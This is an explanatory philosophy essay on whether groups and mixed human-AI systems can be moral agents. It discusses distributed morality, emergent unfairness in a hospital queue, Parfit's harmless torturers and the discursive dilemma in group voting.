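# How moral agency can arise in systems of human, artificial and hybrid agents

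## What moral agency means and what kinds of agents are involved

A moral agent is an agent whose actions count as right or wrong, and count as its own. An adult human is the standard example. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether an organised group, such as a company or a state, can also be a moral agent, and more recently over whether a computer or a robot can. The two disputes have begun to merge because people and programs now work together in hospitals, banks and armies, and the result often depends on several of each. Some philosophers hold that a system of people and programs can itself be a moral agent, while others hold that only its members can be, or only its human members.

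In an invented emergency department, a triage program, a scheduling program and a team of doctors share the work. The triage program ranks patients by clinical urgency and ignores language and income. To keep rooms from standing empty, the scheduling program offers each free room to the most urgent patient whose assessment is complete. The doctors examine patients only once they can understand each other, because a misheard symptom can kill. Two people with the same broken wrist arrive together, and one needs an interpreter. Assessment takes nine minutes for that patient and five for the other, who therefore gets the free room. When the next room opens, the only interpreter is busy elsewhere, so the doctor sees somebody else. Although each rule is sound and nobody wants this result, day after day patients who need an interpreter wait longer than others with the same injuries.

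The assessment times come from a simulated emergency department in *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026), where nine in ten patients of the slower group need communication support and one staff member provides it. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) document a case from scheduling at a large specialty clinic. The kind of software they studied predicts which patients are likely to miss an appointment and schedules them in or right after overbooked slots, because this reduces a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime. Black patients at the clinic had a higher no-show risk, and state-of-the-art scheduling made those in the data set wait about 30 percent longer than the other patients.

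### Bad results, agents and blame

Three claims about a system each need their own support: that its output is morally bad, that it is an agent, and that it deserves blame. People easily move from the first to the third, as when they go from saying "the hospital treats these patients badly" to saying "the hospital is to blame".

A standard and a set of waiting times are enough to test the claim about output. In *Fairness in Healthcare Processes*, Andreswari et al. (2026) state that waiting times in emergency triage may differ across groups only as far as clinical need differs. They note that American law on emergency care also requires equal treatment regardless of language. If two patients with identical wrist injuries wait different lengths of time, the output fails this standard, whoever or whatever produced the difference.

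Whether the system is an agent depends on how it works inside. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent by three conditions. It has states that represent how things are, it has states that set goals, and it can act on its surroundings in pursuit of the goals in line with the representations. Somebody who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three. The doctors meet them as well. The queue that the doctors and the two programs make up together does not, at least as described so far. It has no picture of the situation beyond what its members have, and no goal that the delay serves. Nobody would predict its behaviour any better by supposing that it wants these patients to wait. So the output is bad and there is no further agent that produced it. (A real hospital also has a board, a budget and a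 complaints procedure, and may qualify as an agent on the strength of those.)

Something can also be an agent without being open to blame. If the scheduling program keeps a record of rooms and patients, works towards full rooms, and reassigns people on its own as conditions change, it has a fair claim to be an intentional agent, though a very simple program might better count as a tool. On List's account, an agent is fit to bear responsibility only if it can also judge its choices right or wrong and respond to those judgements, has the information it needs to make them, and controls which option it takes. The program cannot make such judgements. Neither can a toddler, who acts but lacks moral concepts, as Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Even a full moral agent can escape blame. If the hospital's board could judge right and wrong but had no reasonable way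 to learn how long each group waited, it would fail the information condition.

The people in the waiting room are involved as moral patients, beings that others can wrong or whose good matters morally. A newborn is a moral patient but not a moral agent. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) treat who is a moral agent and who is a moral patient as related but separate questions, while noting that some ethical theories make moral agency a condition for mattering morally.

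### What a moral agent has to be like

Brey (2014) describes the usual philosophical notion of a moral agent as a being that is capable of acting morally and that others expect to do so. Philosophers agree on little beyond this. Semler found them using the term for beings that have obligations, must answer to others, deserve praise and blame, or handle moral matters competently, and a being could have some of these features without the rest. Semler defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", roughly something that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does.

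Behdadi and Munthe describe the main split in the debate about machine moral agency, which is between a standard and a functional conception. On the standard conception, a moral agent needs a mind with rationality, free will or autonomy, and conscious experience. The philosopher Deborah Johnson requires beliefs, desires and other mental states that together make up a reason to act and directly cause what the agent's body does. Kenneth Himma requires free choice, deliberation about what one ought to do, and enough understanding of moral rules to apply them correctly in clear cases.

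The functional conception defines moral agency by behaviour and organisation instead. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders name three conditions: the system interacts with its environment, it can change itself without a direct outside trigger, and it can change how it does this in response to its interactions. They add that whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features one chooses to observe when describing it. A scheduling program described line by line is code that carries out instructions, but the same program may meet all three conditions when described by how it deals with rooms and patients.

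Functionalists argue that because nobody can look directly into another person's mind, people recognise moral agents by their conduct, and that moral agency therefore consists in this conduct. That conclusion does not follow, because, as Behdadi and Munthe explain, one can accept conduct as evidence of a mind, and treat a well-behaved machine *as if* it had one, without changing the concept of moral agency. The standard conception also has a weakness. Johnson objects that a machine, however independent, remains the product of human design and decisions. But parents supply a child's genes and much of its upbringing, so a test strict enough to exclude every designed machine on this ground may also exclude people.

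Several positions fall between the two. Semler retains demanding conditions (intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, moral understanding) but argues that none of them requires felt experience. List requires the capacity for moral judgement, whatever the system is made of. For practical purposes, *Black Box Deployed* (2025) sets the philosophical question aside and requires only that a system reliably behave much as a human moral agent would, which includes responding to morally relevant factors, staying open to revision and explaining itself satisfactorily.

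Whether the hospital's scheduling program counts as a moral agent depends on which conception is used. If the program learns from missed appointments, it could be a moral agent for Floridi and Sanders, since its choices help and harm people. For Johnson, it lacks the mental states that would make its behaviour action. List and Semler would exclude it because it lacks moral judgement or moral concepts, but they allow that a better machine could qualify. Floridi and Sanders have the most inclusive of these conceptions, but even they separate agency from blame, treating the program as a possible source of evil but not as a proper target of blame.

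### People, programs and groups

A multi-agent system is a set of agents, human or artificial, whose actions affect one another. Calling it a system does not imply that the set is itself an agent. Floridi's examples, which Heersmink (2016) repeats in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, include a corporation and an autonomous network of drones. An artificial agent is a program or robot that acts towards goals without step-by-step human direction, such as a driverless car. An LLM agent is an artificial agent that runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) used a multi-agent system with no human members, in which three LLM agents debated until they agreed on whether a given person earns more than $50,000 a year.

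People and machines can combine into hybrid agents or mixed groups. A hybrid agent consists of one or more people and machines that work so closely together that one may treat them as a single agent. A drone and its remote pilot may be an example. The machine need not be an agent itself. Heersmink points out that a person and an artefact can together have moral agency even though the artefact has none. A mixed group is an organised group whose members include both human and artificial agents, each of which remains a separate agent. If two doctors and the triage program each cast one vote on whom to admit, and the hospital acted on the majority, the three would form a mixed group. If the group also had representations and goals of its own, it would be a group agent, which is an intentional agent in addition to its members.

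List distinguishes three kinds of "hardware" for agency: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots and programs, and social in organised groups. Not everyone accepts this classification. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classes the legal agency of corporations as conventional, since they own property, sign contracts and appear in court under their own names. It classes the moral agency of corporations as contested, and that of a single machine as controversial. Some theorists argue that language models are not agents at all, because an agent must draw its own boundary and set its own norms of survival, as living things do, and a language model does neither. Engineers use the word in a much weaker sense when they speak of LLM agents.

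### How a whole can have what no part has

Patients who need an interpreter come last in the hospital, although no rule puts them there. Philosophers describe such cases with the word *emergence*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as a relation between the properties of a thing and the properties of its parts. In the broad sense that matters for the hospital, a property of the whole is weakly emergent when it follows from the parts and their organisation but belongs to no part. Mark Bedau, who defended the idea in *Weak Emergence* (1997), called it an "innocent" form of emergence, but his own definition is narrower. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that he counts a state of the whole as weakly emergent when it can be derived from the starting state and the dynamics only by simulation. With two patients and one interpreter, one can work out the delay by hand. A department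 with random treatment times and patients who give up and leave is a better candidate for Bedau's sense, and the researchers who modelled one simulated it day by day.

Strong emergence is different because it involves properties that could not be derived from any account of the parts, and explaining the hospital does not require it.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that combining fair procedures can produce an unfair result. They call a procedure fair when people who are similar for the purpose at hand get similar chances. Their running example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and that an employer bids to show each of them its advertisement with probability 0.5. A grocery service bids for Ana with probability 0.8 and for Ben with probability 0.2, because Ana is much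 more likely to want deliveries. Each advertiser treats people similarly when they are similar in the way that matters for its own product. If the grocer wins whenever both bid, Ana sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1 and Ben sees it with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4, which makes him four times as likely to learn of the job.

The theorem shows that for any two nontrivial tasks, there are procedures that are fair alone but unfair in competition, whatever rule settles the ties. It does not establish how often this happens in practice, though Dwork and Ilvento expect it to be common and point to field studies of online advertising. They also show that parts that look unfair alone can combine into a fair system. So inspecting each part separately cannot establish whether the whole is fair.

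Groups of the LLM agents that judged incomes could also be more or less biased than any of their members. Madigan and colleagues measured bias as the gap in accuracy between judgments about men and about women. In one trio, the members' gaps were 0.108, 0.109 and 0.115 when each worked alone, and the trio's gap was 0.133 or 0.136, depending on how the discussion ran. Another trio was less biased than its least biased member. The proof does not depend on such counts, but the experimental evidence from one trio is thin, and because the test covered 488 people, the rise from 0.115 to 0.136 reflects only a handful of verdicts.

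The bad result can still be explained by the parts and how they fit together. Facts about a whole *supervene* on facts about its parts when the whole cannot differ unless the parts do. Butterfield, in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, glosses the word as determination. Here, the facts about the parts must include how they fit together. Two hospitals with exactly the same staff, programs, patients and order of events will have the same waiting times. Hiring a second interpreter, or holding a room until the first interpreter is free, may change those times. Samorani and colleagues made a similar change for their clinic. They replaced the scheduling objective with one that minimises the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, and the disparity disappeared at a similar cost. Examining the members one by one will miss the problem, because no single member has it, but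 tracing how the rules feed into one another will reveal it.

Supervenience is also stricter than causal influence. The scheduling program's designers shaped it, but two copies can behave differently after learning from different patients, with no difference in the designers. List uses this contrast to distinguish groups from machines. People usually only cause a machine to exist and run, whereas they make up a group, and the group's attitudes depend on theirs. The group's view on a question can still differ from its members' views on it.

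A system can produce a weakly emergent harm without being an agent. For example, a traffic jam can emerge from careful driving, but it has no beliefs or goals. For agency to emerge, the system as a whole would need to have representations and goals and act on them. For moral agency, it would also need to meet any further conditions set by the chosen conception of moral agency.

Four accounts describe how moral agency, or something that serves some of the same functions, could arise in systems of human, artificial and hybrid agents. In Floridi's theory of distributed morality, many interactions that are each morally neutral or negligible can add up to a good or evil result. Theorists of group agency hold that a group with the right decision procedures can form its own judgements and goals and act on them as a moral agent. Others attribute moral agency to people and machines jointly when they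 work together so closely that neither could have performed the act alone. Still others hold that agents who interact repeatedly develop shared norms, and that moral agency arises from following and enforcing them. Opponents reply that only an individual with a mind can be a moral agent, and that talk of a system's wrongdoing is shorthand for what such individuals did or failed to do.

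## Moral outcomes from actions that are neutral one by one

The hospital's delays come from rules that are each harmless on their own. Floridi (2012) offers a general theory of such results, good and bad, in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*. His theory of distributed morality excludes any result that can be broken down into individual human acts that were already good or bad. If nine clerks each steal a little from the same pension fund, the loss may be large, but it is not distributed in his sense because each theft was already wrong.

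### Knowledge that nobody has alone

Floridi's account starts from an example in epistemic logic, the formal study of who knows what. A knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill took it, and B knows only that the car is not in the garage. Neither can work out alone that Jill took the car, but their two pieces of information together entail it. Floridi therefore credits this knowledge to a "supra-agent" C, which consists of A and B. He holds that C can also do something good or evil when A and B each contribute only neutral or negligible acts.

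The comparison makes the idea easy to grasp but does little to prove it. Q follows by a rule of logic from what A and B know, but whether two neutral acts add up to a bad one depends on the facts of the case. Logicians also say that a group has distributed knowledge even if its members have never communicated, because they mean only that Q follows from the pooled information. Perhaps nobody in the group could tell Jill's mother where the car is. This makes C a doubtful model for something that acts. In a footnote, Floridi also makes C's existence depend on the description, since he says C is the agent that one perceives as knowing Q at a level of abstraction that leaves out A and B.

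### Thresholds, inertia and fault tolerance

Distributed morality starts from morally neutral acts, but under some moral theories few acts are neutral. A consequentialist judges acts by their results, and since every act has results, even the way somebody scratches her head or opens a car door might count as slightly good or slightly evil. Floridi rejects this as implausible. He adds two thresholds, one between neutral and good and one between neutral and evil, and counts an act as neutral unless its effects are large enough to cross one of them. He does not say where the thresholds lie and admits that setting them is a serious difficulty.

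Most acts therefore stay neutral, a tendency Floridi calls moral inertia. Some have no moral weight, some have too little, and some cancel each other out. Inertia can keep good acts from having an effect, as when a small donation changes nothing for anyone. It can do the same to bad acts. A driver who speeds down a motorway often hurts nobody because the rest of the system copes, and Floridi calls such an environment fault-tolerant. Although he classes the act as neutral, he still considers the driver irresponsible for relying on a tolerance that would run out if everybody drove like that.

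Floridi evaluates an act by its effect on the well-being of the environment and its inhabitants. People usually ask what an agent intended or which principle it followed, but a system of programs may have no intentions, and talk of its motives would be a metaphor. If a patient with a broken wrist waits an extra hour, the evil is equally large whether a spiteful clerk or a queue caused the delay. Judging acts by their effects lets one standard cover people, programs and whole systems, but that standard does not distinguish malice from bad luck.

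### Aggregation and fragmentation

Suppose the fish in a lake die if it receives more than 100 units of detergent. A thousand automatic washing machines around the lake release 0.2 units each. Each machine's release is far below the threshold, but together they release 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 units, and the fish die. If the same machines were divided equally among four such lakes, each lake would receive 250 × 0.2 = 50 units, and all the fish would survive.

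Spreading the machines over four lakes is an example of what Floridi calls fragmentation, a policy of isolating and dividing up possibly evil acts so that they stay below the threshold. For possibly good acts he recommends aggregation, which means bringing them together until they reach a critical mass. If a village well costs 100 units and four charities each have 250 donors who give 0.2 units, each charity has 50 units and cannot build a well. A joint fund would have 200 units and could build two.

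Most of his own examples involve aggregation. In the (RED) programme, companies such as Apple and Gap donate up to half of their profit on certain products to pay for AIDS medicine in Africa. The Co-operative Bank in Britain issued credit cards linked to charities, and the chosen charity received 25 pence for every £100 a customer spent. A customer who spent £1,000 raised £2.50, but the bank's Oxfam cards raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007.

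These are odd examples of neutral acts, because people who pick the Oxfam card presumably want to help Oxfam, and the bank designed the scheme to raise money for charity. The small acts already have a moral aim, and only their size is negligible. The tragedy of the commons, which Floridi mentions as the classic negative case, fits his definition better, since herders who each add one more cow to a shared pasture don't mean to harm it. Pricing programs that each look for the most profitable price and together keep prices high also fit it better.

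Fragmentation fails if the four lakes drain into one another, because the total is then 200 units again. It also fails if detergent does a little damage at every dose. The total damage to the four lakes then equals the damage to the single lake, but an inspector who records only lakes with more than 100 units will report that the problem has gone away. Floridi's thresholds mark where an effect becomes morally significant, and he leaves open whether they coincide with physical thresholds, such as the amount of detergent that kills the fish. If they do not coincide, dividing a harm into small pieces may only hide it.

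### Infraethics

Floridi proposes to steer distributed morality partly through laws and incentives and partly through what he calls moral enablers, such as trust, reliability, transparency and privacy. A society's enablers make up its *infraethics*, by analogy with infrastructure. Trust helps people act together whether they do good or harm, and Floridi compares this to better pipes, which improve the flow of water but not its quality. He points out that a society of Nazi fanatics could have high levels of trust and even transparency.

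Many people would object that privacy and freedom of expression, which he also lists, are moral values in their own right. He concedes that values and enablers are never separate in reality and that the distinction is an abstraction. It is still useful because it draws attention to things that a search for wrongdoing would miss. One person borrowing a bicycle has no measurable effect on a city's air. A bike-sharing scheme can improve the air, but only if docking stations, payment cards and tracking work together and enough people join. In the hospital, a public record of waiting times by language would be an enabler. It would not treat anyone, but without it the staff could hardly notice the delay. A manager who wanted fewer of the affected patients could use the same record to turn them away.

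### Moral agents without minds

The idea that morality does not require intentions goes back to earlier work on single machines. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a program can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Their three criteria for agency are interactivity (responding to a stimulus), autonomy (changing without a stimulus) and adaptability (changing the rules that govern those changes).

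Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, applies the criteria to things one might watch through a video camera for thirty seconds. A pendulum is autonomous, since it keeps moving unprompted, but it is neither interactive nor adaptable. A postbox is only interactive. A thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. A woman called Alice meets all three criteria, so she counts as an agent at this level of abstraction.

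Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses, illustrates the importance of what the observer can see. Donald Michie described it in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, each of which stands for a position on the board and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose the next move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads that led to the defeat. After a draw the operator replaces each bead used with two, and after a win with four, so losing moves gradually disappear.

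An observer who watches a single game sees Menace respond and choose moves but cannot see it learn. Over a tournament its play visibly improves, and at that level Floridi counts it as an agent. If the observer can also look inside the boxes and read the instructions, they see that the learning is a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. The matchboxes are the same as before, but at this level Menace is no longer adaptable and therefore no longer an agent.

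For an agent to be a moral agent, it must also be able to cause good or evil. Floridi imagines two carers in a hospital, H and W, one of them a human being and the other a program. Both monitor a patient, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures in the light of earlier treatments. H kills the patient, whereas W cures her. If an observer cannot tell which carer is the program, he argues, the observer should accept both as moral agents. He calls this "mindless morality". (His measure of evil is unusual, since it covers any damage to the world understood as a collection of information, but the example works just as well with ordinary harm.)

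A program can be *accountable* in Floridi's sense, meaning it is the source of good or evil, without being *responsible*. Blame requires responsibility, which takes the right intentions. Floridi compares such a program to Oedipus, who killed a man without knowing it was his father, and to rescue dogs, which save lives but treat the search as a game. People can modify, disconnect or delete a harmful program instead of blaming it.

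Critics have objected to the observer's role in deciding what counts as a moral agent. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts a program's user with its designer, who can see the table of rules that controls it. The paper concludes that if the program cannot modify this table, it is not a moral agent at the designer's level of abstraction, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Floridi warns that a similar argument might one day rule out human moral agents, if neuroscientists learned enough about the brain. He also insists that people choose a level of abstraction for a reason and must be able to justify that reason. This answers the charge that any level is acceptable, but the hard question becomes what the observer wants to know rather than what the program is like.

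### How the two claims fit together

The claim that a program can be a moral agent is logically independent of the claim that a system can produce moral results, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Fishing crews can empty a lake without computers, and the program W can cure a patient without belonging to a larger system.

The work on single machines removes an obstacle to distributed morality. If moral evaluation needs no mind, programs can contribute to moral results on the same terms as people, and one can evaluate the whole system without considering its goals. Floridi leaves goals out of his criteria partly because he thinks requiring them would make the distributed morality of groups and institutions unintelligible.

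The two claims also diverge in one respect. A moral agent must be able to do good or evil, but in a pure case of distributed morality no member does either. If the evil is anyone's act, it must be an act of the whole, which must then also meet the three criteria. A company does so in Floridi's example, since it interacts with employees and other organisations, makes internal changes and adapts its strategy. But while everyone who bought a (RED) telephone last year contributed to a good result, it is far from obvious that these buyers, as a group, respond to anything or change how they respond.

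For a single machine, Floridi and Sanders use "threshold" to mean a standard of good behaviour, so that an agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold. A spam filter, for example, might count as good if it misfiles no more than one message in a thousand. In distributed morality, the word means the point at which an effect begins to matter. Suppose a million filters of the same make each stay within the permitted error rate, but all misfile the newsletter of the same small newspaper. Every filter meets its standard, but the newspaper still loses its readers. Holding each agent to its own threshold therefore does not keep their combined effect below the point where it does serious harm.

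### Whether the small acts are neutral

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argues that an act can be wrong even if its effects are negligible. He imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turned a switch a thousand times on one victim. No single turn made a perceptible difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for every victim. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and holds that each acts just as wrongly as in the old days.

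He offers two explanations. One adds up the effects of a single press. If each turn contributes a thousandth of a victim's pain, a press that reaches a thousand victims contributes 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 full measure of severe pain, which is what each torturer used to inflict on one person. For this sum to make sense, pain must be able to get worse without the victim noticing. Parfit thinks that it can. If no turn made the pain any worse, the pain after a thousand turns would be no worse than before the first, which is absurd. (One could escape by denying that "no worse than" carries over from step to step, but he finds that less plausible.)

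Parfit's other explanation is that each torturer knowingly joins a group that causes great suffering, which makes the act wrong even if it harms nobody by itself. He gave up this explanation in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft. There he imagines a torturer's nephew who presses the button on a holiday, when the machines are already half primed. The victims suffer the same whether other torturers or a flash of lightning primed the machines, and Parfit thinks the moral objection is the same too, because it depends on the effect of the nephew's own press.

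Whichever explanation is right, the torturers' acts are not innocent. From the receivers' side, a press of the button is negligible only if we consider each victim separately, and its total effect on all of them is as bad as torturing one person. So it would not be enough for Floridi to reply that he never equated neutral with innocent, as his speeding driver shows, and that he means only that the effects are too small to matter. Acts are better candidates for neutrality when harm has a real threshold, as in the lake, than when each act does a little damage to many people.

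Even where there is a real threshold, a contribution may matter because it might be the one that crosses it. In the lake, 500 releases amount to exactly 100 units, so the 501st crosses the threshold. Suppose a household has no idea how many of the other 999 machines will run and considers every number from 0 to 999 equally likely. The chance that exactly 500 of them run, so that its own release crosses the threshold, is then 1 in 1,000. If crossing the threshold kills 20,000 fish, the expected harm of one wash is 20,000 ÷ 1,000 = 20 fish.

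Parfit uses the same reasoning to defend voting. He assumes that a voter in a large marginal state has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and that the result affects 200 million people. The expected benefit of a vote is then twice what the average American gains from the better candidate (200 million ÷ 100 million = 2). On consequentialist grounds, voting is worthwhile if that average gain is more than half the burden of casting the vote. Small chances also matter when they are repeated. An engineer who ignored a one-in-a-million daily chance that a reactor component fails catastrophically would be making a grave mistake, because many components run for many days.

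The argument from small chances no longer applies when agents know what the others will do. If all the other machines are certain to run, the lake receives 200 units with a given household's wash and 199.8 without it, and the fish die in both cases. In 1984 Parfit would still have called such an act wrong if the agent knew that it belonged to a set of acts that together cause harm. By 1988 he held that in such cases the agents may act wrongly together, in a sense that implies no blame, although none acts wrongly individually. He added that a consequentialist should still refrain if doing so requires no sacrifice and there is any chance that enough others will refrain too. His later view allows something close to distributed morality, but only where a threshold makes each act unnecessary for the harm.

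With programs, one also has to decide which act to examine. Each decision the scheduling program makes about a single room is negligible, but the programmer who wrote its rule settled thousands of these decisions at once, much as the engineer settles a risk that will recur every day. Showing that nobody did anything significant would therefore require showing that the choice of rule was negligible too, which is seldom true of a rule that runs for years.

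### When nobody could have known

Under Parfit's principle about groups, an act is wrong only if each member knows that enough others will act in the same way and that together they will cause suffering. The torturers know this, but the hospital's doctors and programmers may not. Each group may have tested its own rule carefully and had no reason to expect that the rules together would delay patients who need an interpreter.

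Parfit distinguishes two kinds of wrongness in such cases. An act is objectively wrong if it would be wrong given all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively wrong if it is wrong given what the agent had reason to believe. A utilitarian might say that Hitler's parents acted objectively wrongly when they had a child, but that nobody should blame them because they could not have known what he would do. Blame depends on subjective wrongness. The argument from small chances does not change this, because only the chances that the agents had reason to consider count.

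Floridi's claim is partly right, because people and programs can together cause serious harm even when no person involved did anything blameworthy. Floridi has since argued that everyone who contributes to such a result can be responsible for it, whether or not they were at fault. But once someone has measured the waiting times, the staff know what their rules do together, and keeping those rules unchanged is no longer a neutral act. Even before then, a hospital that had good reason to suspect a problem and never checked could not use ignorance as an excuse.

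### A result without an agent

A harm that nobody intended may not be the act of any agent. If a thousand washing machines drain into a lake and many fish die, it is hard to see what positing another agent besides the machines' owners would add to the explanation. Brey offers a vocabulary for such cases. He calls any component of a network that has moral implications a *moral factor*, as an alternative to treating artefacts as moral agents. One can then trace how washing machines, drains and habits contribute to the harm without asking which of them acted.

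*A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) makes a related objection to calling single machines moral agents. A program that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients may have important moral consequences, but these do not show that it understands justice or harm, so its moral role does not by itself make it a moral agent. The paper also objects to making agency depend on the chosen level of abstraction. Parfit's doubts extend to groups of people. Parfit writes that a group's decision is not a decision over and above those of its members, and that people merely attribute it to the group according to certain rules.

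The best reply combines the two halves of Floridi's theory. The hospital's queue can be described at a level that shows arrivals, waiting times and changes over several months, but no individual doctors or programs. At this level, the queue is interactive because it changes when patients arrive. It is autonomous because it also changes when nobody arrives, as treatments end and rooms become free. If the scheduling program learns from past visits, the rules by which the queue changes also change, which makes it adaptable. Since the queue can also do patients good or harm, it then meets the criteria for a moral agent. This description also has a practical use, because inspecting the doctors and programs one by one will reveal nothing to correct, so it makes sense to monitor and repair the whole system.

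This reply works under Floridi's criteria, but it would also make moral agents of too many other things, such as the influenza virus. Viewed as one population over several years, the virus responds to its hosts, mutates without being prompted and changes how it responds. It also makes people ill, and epidemiologists have good practical reasons to monitor it as a whole. Yet hardly anyone would call it a moral agent. List's definition of an intentional agent is an obvious candidate for a further condition that would exclude the virus, which, like the queue, has no representation of the world and no goals. An organised group such as a hospital board may have both, because its members can vote on what to believe and what to aim for, and then act on the result.

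## Organised groups as moral agents in their own right

The American philosopher Peter French based an early theory of corporate moral agency on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, the procedures by which an organised group, such as a hospital board, reaches its decisions. The structure consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who holds which position, and rules that determine when an act by someone in one of these positions counts as an act of the corporation. For example, a hospital has ordered forty beds if its purchasing manager signs the order within her budget, but not if she signs the same form as a joke at a party. French argued that a corporation with such a structure has intentions and bears moral responsibility in much the same way as a person.

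People can also act together without forming an agent of this kind. Two porters who carry a patient downstairs share an aim, and each adjusts to the other's steps. Once they set the stretcher down, nothing remains that has beliefs or goals except the porters themselves. List distinguishes such joint action from group agency, which requires the group itself to meet his three conditions (representations, goals and the capacity to act on them). A board can meet them. Its minutes may record that the roof leaks, its budget may set money aside for repairs, and its staff may hire a roofer, even if everyone who voted for the repair has since retired.

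In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that organised groups are real agents because good explanations of social life need them. An economist predicts that an airline will drop a route because the airline wants profits and believes that the route loses money. If she tried to explain the decision through individual employees instead, she would have to follow thousands of meetings and messages, and she would still miss that the airline would have dropped the route with different employees too. Scientists accept that unobservable things exist when their best theories need them, and List applies the same standard to group agents. List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, likewise hold that there are corporate agents over and above the people who compose them.

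A group's decisions plainly come from its members, so the claim that a group is an agent "over and above" them needs support. The usual evidence is that a group can believe or decide something that its members do not. A committee of three is enough to show how.

### Three votes and a contradiction

Suppose the hospital has a release committee that decides whether updated versions of the scheduling program may go into use. Its members are a doctor, an engineer and an AI reviewer that reads the test results and votes. The committee must refuse release if and only if the risk to patients is high (*p*) and a safer option exists (*q*). If there is no safer option, a risky program may still be better for patients than none. The three members judge as follows.

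| | Is the risk high? (*p*) | Does a safer option exist? (*q*) | Refuse release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| Engineer | yes | no | no |
| AI reviewer | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member applies the rule correctly, but the majority judgements are inconsistent, because the committee accepts both conditions for refusal but rejects refusal. If the members vote only on whether to refuse, the program goes into use by two votes to one. If they vote on *p* and *q* and then apply the rule to the results, the committee refuses, although two of its three members would not.

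The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in the 1980s for courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and the judges divide just as the committee does. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, traces a similar example to 1921. Lawyers know the problem as the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise in any group that reasons about connected questions.

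They also give a case in which a group makes a decision that every one of its members opposes. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different point, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each point, so if the company votes on each point separately, it will make the sacrifice.

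Such cases need not be common. If each member of the release committee answered both questions by tossing a coin, there would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations. The two ways of voting disagree only when one member accepts both claims, another only *p* and the third only *q*. This happens in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9 percent. The figure for real members could be higher or lower.

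Even a rare mismatch affects how the group's views relate to its members' views. Suppose the AI reviewer had accepted *p* and rejected *q*, like the engineer. The votes on refusal would still be one for and two against, but the committee would now reject *q* and allow the release. So the members' views on refusal aren't enough to determine the committee's decision on it. The committee's view still supervenes on the members' views, but on their views on all the questions taken together, along with the procedure.

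### What no voting rule can do

A different way of counting votes might seem to solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no method can meet the following requirements together, provided that the group has at least two members and must judge two independent claims and their combination:

- The method works for every combination of consistent and complete judgements that the members might have (universal domain).
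- The group's own judgements are consistent, and for each claim it accepts either the claim or its negation (collective rationality).
- All members count equally (anonymity).
- The group's judgement on each claim depends only on the members' judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim (systematicity).

The proof for a committee of three starts from equal treatment of members and claims, which means that only the number of supporters can matter. In the table, *p*, *q* and the claim that *p* and *q* are not both true each have two supporters, so the committee must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting them requires accepting their negations, which are that the risk is not high, that no safer option exists, and that the risk is high and a safer option exists. These also contradict each other. In a committee of two that disagrees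 about *p*, the claim and its negation have one supporter each, so the method would have to accept both or neither.

A group can avoid this problem only by giving up at least one requirement. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed that if it gives up only equality among members, one member's judgements must always decide. The group could instead demand a larger majority. List and Pettit report that judgements on *k* claims stay consistent if the group accepts a claim only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support it. With three claims, this means more than two thirds, which in a committee of three means everyone. The committee would then reach no view on *p*, *q* or refusal, and what happens to the program would depend on the default.

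Voting on the premises gives up systematicity, since the committee treats the question of refusal differently from the others. It suits groups that must justify their decisions, such as courts and promotion committees, but it depends on agreement about which claims are the premises. A member who is surer about whether to refuse than about the size of the risk could reasonably work backwards and reject *p* or *q*. The procedure also gives members an incentive to misreport their views. The engineer, who wants the program released, can get her way by voting against *p* even though she believes it. The minutes would then record that the risk is not high, when two of the three members think it is.

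Groups that pursue a purpose over time face the same difficulty even if they never vote on several questions at once. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to lower taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. The party could follow the majority in each vote and still end up with an inconsistent programme. To have a programme it can act on, the party must either let the earlier votes constrain the new one or revise them.

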